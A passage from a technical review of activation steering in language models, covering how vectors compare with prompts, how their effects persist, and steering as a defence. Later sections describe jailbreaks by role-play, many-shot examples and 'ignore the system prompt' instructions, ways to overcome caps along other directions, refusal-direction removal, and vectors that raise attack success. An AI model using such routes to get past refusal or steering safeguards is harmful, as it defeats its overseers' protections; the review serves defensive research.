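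To separate the two, they computed the average difference between activations after correct and incorrect answers, and added this vector to Gemma-3-4B's activations on questions about social bias and safety. Adding it favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong. Vectors built separately from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and questions where it preferred the wrong one pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, even though both were supposed to point from wrong answers to correct ones.

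A simple version of this idea replaces addition with multiplication:

log-odds with steering = (1 + k·m) × log-odds without steering

This formula is more specific than the prediction by Yu and colleagues, which covers only which answer gains more, but it shows how an instruction could change the vector's effect. Suppose k·m is 0.5. A model with log-odds of 1 for the correct answer (73%) moves to 1.5 (82%), while one with log-odds of −1 (27%) moves to −1.5 (18%). An instruction that changed which answer the model preferred would then reverse the vector's effect on the correct answer. Yu and colleagues did not test such instructions.

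Their account may also help explain the reversals between questions that Tan and colleagues observed, but answer format is another cause. The effect of steering often depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors.

The effect of steering with the preference vector depends on the persona in the prompt. Under the default assistant persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points lower than similar harmless ones. Under an evil persona, it scored them 1.2 points higher. Gilg and colleagues found that adding the vector seemed to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was. The default assistant rarely behaves in an evil way, so a floor effect could hide a small change. But the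 reversed scores suggest instead that the vector strengthens whatever the current persona prefers. A developer who tested the vector only on the default assistant would miss its effects when a user assigns the model another role.

### What an instruction can do that a vector cannot

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge as well as a tendency to behave a certain way. Steered replies were also far less relevant to the question than prompted ones (44 against about 80). The study tested each method separately, so its results don't show whether adding a steering vector to a role-play instruction helps or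 harms the imitation.

Steering can also fail when the vector is derived from a negative instruction. Stolfo and colleagues tried to compute a vector for avoiding a word by comparing requests with and without an instruction not to use it, but adding the vector made the word more likely. The vector apparently captured the instruction's mention of the word but not the prohibition. They solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting that vector instead. In one example, the model used "steps" despite an instruction not to use the word "step", and subtracting the vector removed "steps" from the output.

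Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show a similar problem with two ethical theories. Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B about moral dilemmas, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory. An instruction to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The gap between the two changes ranged from three-quarters of a point to one point.

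They then built a vector for each theory by comparing an instruction to use that theory with a neutral instruction. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect, and some pairs of steered answers were word-for-word identical. Both vectors mostly represented a request to apply some ethical theory. The part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, did push in different directions, so the method can separate some competing behaviours.

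Steering with only the part of a vector that distinguishes the theories helped a little. At its natural size, this part produced about 10% of the instruction's effect, no more than a random direction did. Increasing the strength raised this to between 25% and 40% before the answers got worse. Xu and Sun did not combine vectors with instructions, but these results suggest that a Kantian vector would not reliably oppose a utilitarian instruction.

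They also tried to copy the instruction's effect directly. They replaced the activations at every layer for the last token of a neutral prompt with those from a prompt that contained the instruction. The model then gave the same next-token probabilities as it did with the instruction, but the full answer showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. A written instruction stays in the key-value cache, where the model can attend to it at every later token, and changing the activations at a single position does not reproduce this.

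## How long a steering effect lasts across tokens and turns

What a steering vector leaves in the key-value cache for later tokens to read depends on the token positions at which the experimenter adds it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared four common placements in two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each placement they looked for the lowest strength at which most replies began to turn into nonsense, and used it as the upper limit in their experiments:

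| Steered positions | Altered cache entries | Limit in Gemma | Limit in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | The whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | One | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | The reply, token by token | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | Everything | 3 | 3 |

All the vectors were differences of means, so the limits are comparable. A strength of 20 is four times the limit for steering the whole prompt, but less than half the limit for steering its last token. A reported steering strength is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which tokens were steered. The limits are rough, because Gao and colleagues chose round numbers and let the models write only 32 tokens. A reply that is coherent for 32 tokens may still break down later.

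The placements also take effect at different times. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last prompt token, so steering that prompt token directly changes how the reply opens. Steering that starts at the first output token can only affect the tokens after it.

### Dilution: why a single push can fade

Once steering stops, the vector can influence later tokens only through attention to steered positions and through the words it has already changed. The following illustration covers attention alone. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The head then picks up the vector in proportion to the share of those positions that are steered:

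| Tokens written so far | Last prompt token steered | All prompt tokens steered | All output tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 1,900 | 0.05% | 5% | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies to written instructions. An instruction that takes up ten of the 100 prompt tokens starts with 10% of this head's attention and has 0.5% after 1,900 more tokens. Real heads weight some tokens more than others, which slows the decline. If a head gave one steered token 100 times the weight of any other, that token would receive half of the attention among 100 positions, but only 9% among 1,000.

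A higher strength can compensate for having fewer steered positions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive the strength β at which steering one position j has about the same effect on a head's output as steering a whole set of positions at strength λ:

β = λ × (total attention weight on the set) / (attention weight on j)

If attention is spread evenly, steering one position instead of 100 takes 100 times the strength to produce the same effect. The effects match exactly if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula in OLMo 3 7B by comparing one steered position with 128 positions steered at 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the closest match on average. The formula may partly explain why the models tested by Gao and colleagues tolerated 10 to 16 times more strength on one prompt token than on the whole prompt,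 but not why they tolerated just as much on every output token.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, provide some evidence of dilution in real models. They trained vectors that act on only four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two, and compared them with vectors that act on every token of the prompt and reply. The task was to work a given concept into the answer. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency:

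| Model | Short prompts, all tokens | Short prompts, four tokens | Long prompts, all tokens | Long prompts, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

The short prompts were ordinary instructions, and the long ones were maths problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. In the Gemma models, four-token steering was slightly better on the short prompts and clearly worse on the long ones, as expected from dilution. In Qwen, it scored almost the same on both. The task changed along with the length, so length may not be the only cause. Steering every token also greatly reduced accuracy on the maths problems. Qwen solved 97% of them without steering, 78% with four steered tokens and 7% with every token steered.

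Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for steering a few prompt tokens differs from the best direction for steering all tokens. Reusing a vector made for one placement is therefore not a fair test of another.

### Accumulation: why constant steering can end in repetition

Steering every output token keeps the effect from being diluted but makes the context increasingly abnormal. If a 100-token prompt is left unsteered, steered positions make up half of the context after 100 output tokens and 95% after 1,900. Each new token attends to these altered positions and also has the vector added to it.

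The steering effect can build up only so far through the cache alone. When steering acts at one layer, it alters keys and values only in the layers above. For a given text, the layers below compute the same numbers as they would without steering, so the effect cannot return to the steered layer through the cache. It can return through the words the model writes, because a steered word makes similar words more likely, and the vector is added at each of those too. This loop has no such limit, which may be why oversteered models often repeat themselves.

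Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, saw this happen when steering Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning. The directions came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. With constant strength, some answers turned into one repeated word, such as "Since". Xie then reduced the strength with each generated token t:

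m_t = m₀ / (1 + ωt)^k

Here m₀ is the initial strength, while ω and k set how fast it falls. In the maths experiments, the strength started high and fell to 1 within about nine tokens. This reduced the repetition, and the models still reasoned step by step.

The one-time cache edit by Belitsky and colleagues avoids this build-up because it changes the keys and values of a prompt token that the model has already processed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit raised accuracy on science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On maths word problems, the edit slightly lowered accuracy, from 68.5% to 67.2%.

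### Twenty turns of conversation

Most steering experiments stop after one reply. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) followed steered conversations for 20 turns in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their method starts with the difference between the mean activation for a target concept and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the part that lies along directions in which examples of the target vary more than examples of other concepts. This is meant to remove incidental features of the examples, such as a shared topic or writing style.

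They tested Qwen3-8B on five concepts: textures, regulatory and pharmaceutical terms, negative reviews of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. Each method had 30 conversations, six per concept. The first message was an ordinary request, and the other 19 were generic follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. Replies could be up to 300 tokens long, and the steered cache stayed in place throughout. Another model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three and the last three turns:

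| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

(Linear-AcT shifts and rescales activations at several layers instead of adding a vector at one.)

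With contrastive activation addition, the concept was as common at the end as at the start, but most replies had collapsed into loops, as accumulation would produce. With a system prompt telling the model to focus on the concept in all its responses, every reply was fluent, but more of them omitted the concept by the end. The instruction was plausibly diluted, since up to 6,000 tokens of replies could follow that one sentence by the last turn. The loss resembles the persona drift that Lu and colleagues observed in long conversations. A developer choosing between a vector and a system prompt therefore can't assume that the prompt's effect stays constant.

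Contrastive activation addition may have collapsed as much because of the strength used as because of the method itself. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on the first turn, and at the strength they chose for this method, a third of the early replies were already not fluent. The steering effect might have lasted longer with a weaker or decaying strength.

The new method's lead over the system prompt at the end is also uncertain. Each figure is based on 90 replies, so the nine-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if all the replies were independent, and replies from the same conversation are not. Xenos and colleagues tested the system prompt and the vectors separately, so their results don't show whether adding a vector could keep a model following an instruction as its effect fades.

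### Brief steering with lasting effects

Zhu and Zhu found that steering can affect a model's output long after the intervention stops. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, changing sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text.

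Steering one to five tokens often had most of the effect of steering every token, and it did less damage to general ability. In one example, a single steered token made OLMo 3 7B open with "Sorry", and the model then refused without further steering. In maths tasks, steering at the very start changed the format of the final answer. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect, because the model has to reason before it gives that answer. However, Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength separately for each duration, so stronger steering could have compensated for a shorter duration.

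In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered repeatedly but at few positions, to stop reasoning models from checking their work over and over. Vitenko used a pair of models that translate activations into text and back, and edited the text to predict the next step of the solution instead of a doubt. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original texts. While Qwen3-1.7B reasoned, Vitenko added this vector at paragraph breaks, scaled to the length of the activation. In a test, steering at every break removed 99–100% of the doubts from the first paragraph to the 50th.

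This shows that renewed steering kept working, but not how long the effect of a single application would last. The count also covers only paragraphs whose first sentence contains an English doubt marker such as "Wait". On hard competition problems, the same model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts, and the count would miss any doubts expressed in Chinese. Loops still occurred with this method. When the steering strength was too high, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, reached the length limit in 39% of attempts.

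The main results of the three studies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used steering for different purposes. Whether a model refuses depends largely on how its reply begins, and it needs to choose an answer format only once. A concept such as islands, however, has to come up again in each of 20 replies to questions that never mention it. Expressions of doubt also recur, but Vitenko steered at the points where the model was about to start a new paragraph, which is where they would have appeared.

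The tests also differed in how many cache entries they altered. Vitenko altered one per paragraph, and Zhu and Zhu altered at most five in total. Xenos and colleagues steered every token of every reply, which could alter thousands of entries. Only their test included new user messages. No study has varied the number of turns while holding the behaviour, placement and amount of text constant, so the effect of turns alone is unknown.

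### Altered state or written text

A steering effect can persist because the cache still holds altered keys and values, or because the model has written words that call for more of the same. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter can separate them by combining the two kinds of text with the two kinds of cache:

| | Ordinary cache | Steered cache |
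|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Baseline | Effect of the state |
| Text written under steering | Effect of the text | Both |

The experimenter measures the effect of the text by having the unsteered model continue from a reply that the steered model wrote. The experimenter measures the effect of the state by steering the model while it reads an ordinary reply, then switching steering off. Comparing all four combinations of text and state also shows whether the two effects are additive.

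Vitenko ran part of this comparison by taking 789 answers written under steering and passing the same text through the model twice, once with steering and once without. The edits in the cache had little effect, since 99.1% of later tokens' probabilities changed by less than 20%. Any lasting influence must therefore have come mainly from the text. This may not hold for steering at every token, which changes far more of the cache.

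In the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, which also kept the text fixed, the altered state affected later predictions, at least until new tosses contradicted it.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

Sometimes a steering effect ends while the experimenter is still adding the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B announced a mistake and started again in 7.4% of replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

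In one case, steering towards body positions led the model to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, raising its score from 0 to 75. Steering still affected this second explanation, which included an irrelevant law of optics.

To test whether off-topic text alone triggers such corrections, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply. The model tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. The steered model tried in 2–3% of cases and succeeded in half of them. Off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and steering makes attempts rarer and less likely to succeed.

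After a steered model corrects itself and returns to the question, its own recent on-topic sentences might keep it there. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave a steered model an on-topic opening as long as the text that followed a natural correction. Natural corrections improved the rest of the reply 2.1 times as much as these openings did, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The remainder could come from the model's internal state or from earlier text, such as the sentence in which the model pointed out its mistake.

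They also looked for features involved in the corrections. Setting 26 candidate features to zero cut the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

A prompt can make this resistance much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 31.7% of replies. The share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed at about half. An ordinary instruction to stay on topic might therefore lead a model to undo safety steering partway through a reply. However, the experiments steered the model towards irrelevant topics, which makes mistakes easy to notice, while a model steered to be more cautious or polite may write nothing that looks like an error.

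### Steering as memory

In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a statement about the user, followed by a few ordinary messages, and recorded how the statement changed the activations in three late layers. In a later session without the statement, Jumle added this change back whenever the conversation turned to a similar subject. About 98% of replies to unrelated questions stayed identical, so the change was rarely active where it should not have been.

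When a task required a fact such as the name of the user's dog, the steered models used it properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the prompt stated the fact. At higher steering strengths, they mostly repeated the name in a loop.

General leanings, such as being vegetarian, did somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stored change moved recommendations towards the user's leaning by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, while the written statement moved them by 0.72 and 0.81. With the stored change at twice the strength, the original judge rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. Jumle had preregistered the prediction that leanings would carry over at both strengths. That prediction failed, although a panel of judges from other model families found a clear effect at the higher strength.

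Jumle's explanation is that attention works out what a written statement implies for each new question, while a stored vector is a fixed average. A preference for vegetarian food pushes answers to any question about meals in the same direction, so much of it survives averaging. A dog's name is useful at only one point in a sentence, so less of it survives. This limit applies to a vector added at every position, not to altered state in general. A saved key-value cache, for example, keeps a separate entry for each token, so attention can still look up a fact in it.

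A stored dislike could even act as a preference. When Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting the activations for no statement from those for the statement, the vector mainly represented jazz, and later replies recommended it. Stolfo and colleagues had the same problem with their vector for avoiding a word. Jumle then subtracted the activations for an opposite statement, that the user is a huge jazz fan, instead. This removed the shared topic and kept the attitude, and the models moved away from the things the user disliked.

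## Steering as a defence against adversarial prompts

An attacker can add examples, instructions or a fictional role to a prompt until the model misbehaves, but usually can't edit the model's activations directly. The company that runs the model can therefore steer against the unwanted behaviour whatever the prompt contains. A strong enough prompt can still outweigh an added steering vector. Removing or capping a direction in the activations overrides the prompt, but only along that direction.

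### Shifts, removal and caps under pressure

Let p be the activation's component along a direction that promotes an unwanted behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls an upper limit on p a cap and a lower limit a floor. (In these terms the activation capping of Lu and colleagues is a floor.)

In the invented example below, stronger attacks raise p, and the log-odds of misbehaviour are p − 4:

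| Prompt | p | No edit | Shift by −3 | Removal | Cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Weak attack | 3 | 27% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Strong attack | 6 | 88% | 27% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Very strong attack | 10 | 99.8% | 95% | 1.8% | 12% |

The shift divides the odds of misbehaviour by 20 in every row. This stops most weak attacks, but the very strong attack still succeeds 95% of the time. The cap has no effect on the ordinary prompt and holds the misbehaviour rate at 12% under every attack.

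Capping therefore interacts with the prompt by design. For the ordinary prompt and the strong attack, the interaction contrasts in log-odds are

shift: −1 − (−6) − 2 + (−3) = 0

cap: −2 − (−3) − 2 + (−3) = −4

Changing the scale cannot remove the interaction between the cap and the prompt, because on any scale the cap has an effect under attack and none on the ordinary prompt. Developers want a safeguard to work this way, but an experimenter who tested the cap only on ordinary prompts would conclude that it does nothing.

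Removal also holds the rate constant under attack, but it changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts too. If a prompt has pushed p below zero, removal raises p to zero and makes the behaviour more likely. Zero may also be an unusual value for the model. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant that sets the component to its average over examples without the behaviour. Bao and colleagues describe a more general operation, clamping, which sets the component to any chosen constant.

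A cap protects only against changes along the capped direction. Suppose the log-odds are p + q − 4, where q is the component along a second direction, and an attack raises p to 6 and q to 3. With p capped at 2, the log-odds are 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the attack succeeds 73% of the time. An attacker who can keep raising q will eventually overcome the cap, just as one who can keep raising p will overcome a fixed shift.

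Some defences instead adjust the amount of steering to the prompt. One method in *SteeringSafety* steers only when the activation is similar enough to a chosen "condition" vector. *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes the vector it adds by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix, and the result is large for malicious prompts and close to zero for harmless ones. Both methods need harmful prompts to produce different activations from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues found that after 16 bad examples, the activations for a harmful question had moved to the region typical of harmless ones. A defence that relied on those activations might therefore steer less as the attack got stronger. This is only a possible weakness so far, since *AlphaSteer* reports that higher steering strengths blocked more of every jailbreak it tested.

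### A vector compared with a written instruction

A developer can also try to suppress a behaviour by forbidding it in the system prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared such instructions with steering vectors on Google's open-weight Gemma models, with and without attacks.

They trained each vector on 72 pairs of replies to the same request. One reply in each pair contained a target concept (y_c) and the other did not (y). With the vector added at a random positive strength, training makes the reply with the concept more likely than the ordinary one by increasing

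Δ⁺ = β · log p(y_c)/|y_c| − log p(y)/|y|

Here |y| is the length of the reply in tokens, and β gives more weight to concept replies to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two replies. For this term, the method removes any positive component along the vector instead of adding the vector. Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

Wu and colleagues used removal in training, but in their tests they suppressed concepts by adding the vector at a negative strength. Their results therefore show how well a fixed shift resists attacks, but not whether removal would have done better.

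The first test had no attack. Another model reworded ordinary requests so that they asked for a topic such as online gambling, and the defence was either a system prompt telling the model to avoid the topic or the negative vector. AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 on absence of the topic, on following the rest of the request, and on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which one low score pulls down sharply, so scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0 rather than their ordinary average of 1.5. The system prompt did better than the vector, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 in Gemma-3-12B.

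In the second test, the user's message also told the model to ignore the system prompt. The vector now did much better than the system prompt, which suggests that the attack reversed the ranking. But this test also used different concepts and a different way of scoring them. It covered 20 formatting rules, such as using only capital letters, and simple programs checked whether the replies followed them. Wu and colleagues also scored the same rules without the attack, which allows a fairer comparison:

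| Model | Defence | Topics, no attack | Rules, no attack | Rules, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | System prompt before the request | 1.297 | 0.769 | 0.427 |
| | System prompt after the request | – | 0.815 | 0.171 |
| | Vector | 1.035 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | System prompt before the request | 1.258 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| | System prompt after the request | – | 0.815 | 0.135 |
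| | Vector | 1.031 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

On the formatting rules, the vector was already ahead before the attack, so the ranking changed because of the new concepts and scoring, not the attack. The attack did widen the gap. It lowered the vector's score by 21–24%, compared with 44–64% for the system prompt placed before the request and 79–83% for the system prompt placed after it.

The wording of the attack may explain why it harmed the later system prompt most. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the attack is an instruction to ignore the instructions that follow it, and the later system prompt comes right after. A differently worded attack might have done more harm to a system prompt at the start.

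The scores don't measure how often the model broke a rule, because a defence can also lose points for clumsy or irrelevant replies. The tables also omit an undefended model, so readers can't tell how much each defence helped or whether its effect and the attack's were additive. The comparison may also slightly favour the vector, because Wu and colleagues chose its strength using the unattacked rules, while another model simply wrote the system prompts.

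The vector was also better at suppressing rules that called for emojis, exclamation marks or replies in a foreign language than rules about the past tense, passive sentences or paragraph spacing. Wu and colleagues suggest that the vector learns more during training about formats that the model rarely uses on its own. In one example, a user asked for gift-wrapping instructions in capital letters only. The steered model introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters" but wrote it in ordinary text.

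### Many examples against a fixed shift

Wu and colleagues also tested many-shot attacks on Gemma-3-12B. The prompts contained up to 200 questions with answers that broke the system prompt's formatting rule, followed by a request that broke it too. As the number of examples grew, the steering vector did much better than a system prompt placed at the start of the input and about as well as one placed at the end. With the system prompt at the end, the model also often repeated its hidden instructions in the reply.

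In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, a fixed shift only increases the number of examples needed to override the vector, so the vector should still fail if the prompt gets long enough. Its success against 200 examples does not contradict this. With the invented constants used earlier for the formula, a strength of −12 puts the crossover point at 256 examples, so a test with 200 would end before the defence failed.

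The steering was strong, because Wu and colleagues chose the range of strengths so that the added vector would be roughly as long as a typical activation. A vector this large may fall outside the range in which the effects of steering and examples add. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at extreme strengths, the vector overrides the prompt. If this was already happening to some extent in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the examples would have lost influence along with the rest of the prompt.

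The placement of the steering also favoured the vector. Wu and colleagues steered only the last 100 tokens of the prompt and all of the output. The cached keys and values of most examples therefore stayed unchanged, and the model could still read them normally. But each new output token was steered at full strength, so a longer prompt did not dilute the vector's effect.

The final request may have weakened the test because it asked for the forbidden format directly. If the model was already likely to comply without any examples, adding 200 might have made little difference. A better test of the prediction would keep the final request neutral and, at each of several fixed steering strengths, add examples until the steering failed. If the formula is right, stronger steering should take more examples to overcome, and the numbers should match the predictions.

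### Holding the model in its assistant persona

Many jailbreak prompts contain a role for the model to play, such as an extremist or a criminal, and a question that suits the role. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of such roles and harmful questions on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful replies in 65.3–88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received the questions alone.

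To find a direction for the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They averaged the activations for each character that a model fully adopted, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average activation of the ordinary assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis. Adding it as a fixed shift made harmful replies less common in all three models, which usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and had to suggest ways to disrupt companies, the steered version proposed boycotts and complaints to regulators.

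Lu and colleagues tested capping only on Qwen and Llama. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This reduction is relative, so an attack that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed about 32% of the time, far more often than the same question asked without a jailbreak. The real benefit may be somewhat smaller, because they chose the layers and floor that performed best on these same tests. The jailbreaks also came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to defeat capping.

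Capping may leave so many attacks successful partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not harmfulness. Playing an angel moved the model about as far from the assistant as playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asked them a harmful one. The model's position on the axis during the first answer correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful replies to the second question, which explains only 15–27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so keeping them there should help, but other aspects of the role can still affect how harmful the replies are.

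One conversation with Qwen shows that a model can also return to its usual persona without steering. The user told it to play a broker in insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought its activations back to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. With capping, the model still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

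### Drift without an attacker

In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, models drift from the assistant persona even when nobody is trying to make them. Lu and colleagues measured this by having three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic area. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing.

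The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. A numerical representation of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The second figure can be low even if messages do move the model, because when consecutive messages are similar, the position barely changes and much of the remaining change is noise.

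A model may therefore stay away from its usual persona because each new message pushes it away, even if the pushes do not accumulate. If so, a steering shift strong enough to counter the most provocative message might still be strong enough many turns later. However, users respond to what the model has written, so its earlier replies still indirectly affect how far it is from that persona.

Lu and colleagues replayed several harmful conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user believed they were awakening Qwen to consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model endorsed the belief, while the capped model answered more cautiously and guided the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama encouraged a distressed user's withdrawal from the world. With capping, it treated suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact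 with other people. Both replays reused the user's original messages, but real users would have responded to the new replies, so the conversations might have gone differently.

Prompts can also reduce drift, but how much depends on their content. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested ways to keep models in assigned personas, with 200 simulated conversations per method. Repeating the full persona description or adding a reminder to reflect on it slowed the drift by 22–38%. Specific instructions about what to correct, given only when drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. The threshold probably doesn't explain the difference, because repeating the full description at fixed times and repeating it only after drift produced almost the same final persona scores (13.2 and 12.9, compared with 7.6 without any reminder).

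A reminder can also appear to work for reasons unrelated to the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, tested a 78-token exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the required format. The exchange raised compliance with four new format rules by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well. Studies that compare capping with reminders need such a placebo.

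### The number of directions behind refusal

Removing or capping one direction can control a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on that direction in every context. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is true of refusal. It defines the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably produce the behaviour when added and reliably suppress it when removed, and beyond which more directions help little.

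With several directions, removal becomes

h − P·h

where P·h is the part of the activation that any combination of those directions can make up. Wang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found the directions with three statistical methods and removed them from the middle third of the layers.

The researchers studied two causes of refusal. Safety training makes models refuse harmful requests, and a written instruction can make them refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. To study refusals caused by safety training, the researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For refusals caused by an instruction, they compared refusals with normal answers to the same harmless requests.

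One direction was enough to control refusal caused by safety training. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Using more directions helped little. But different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well, so none of them is the only refusal direction.

When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, removing the safety direction hardly affected refusal, so the context produced the behaviour despite the removal. Removing directions computed from general refusals was no more effective. In Llama, removing even five of them did not suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, it changed some refusals but also made many replies incoherent.

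Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different internal structures. The choice of layers may also partly explain the result, because the last third of the network could have written a removed direction back into the residual stream. The study covered only two small models and one behaviour, with 50 test prompts per setting. It also tested whether removal could stop the models from refusing, whereas a safeguard has to stop an attacker from switching refusal off. A developer could keep the activation along one refusal direction above a minimum, but it is not known whether an attack could still suppress refusal through the others.

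### Steering that makes jailbreaks easier

A vector that suppresses one behaviour can weaken a model's defences elsewhere. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive activation addition for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, asked directly or with one of two simple jailbreak templates.

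Steering raised the success rate of attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as might be expected of vectors that make a model more agreeable. But steering towards coordination with other AIs made attacks less successful. Some vectors also raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests, without any jailbreak. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised this rate from 4% to 42%.

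The effects were usually larger under attack. The table gives the average size of the change in percentage points, in either direction, across all traits and strengths:

| Model | No jailbreak | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
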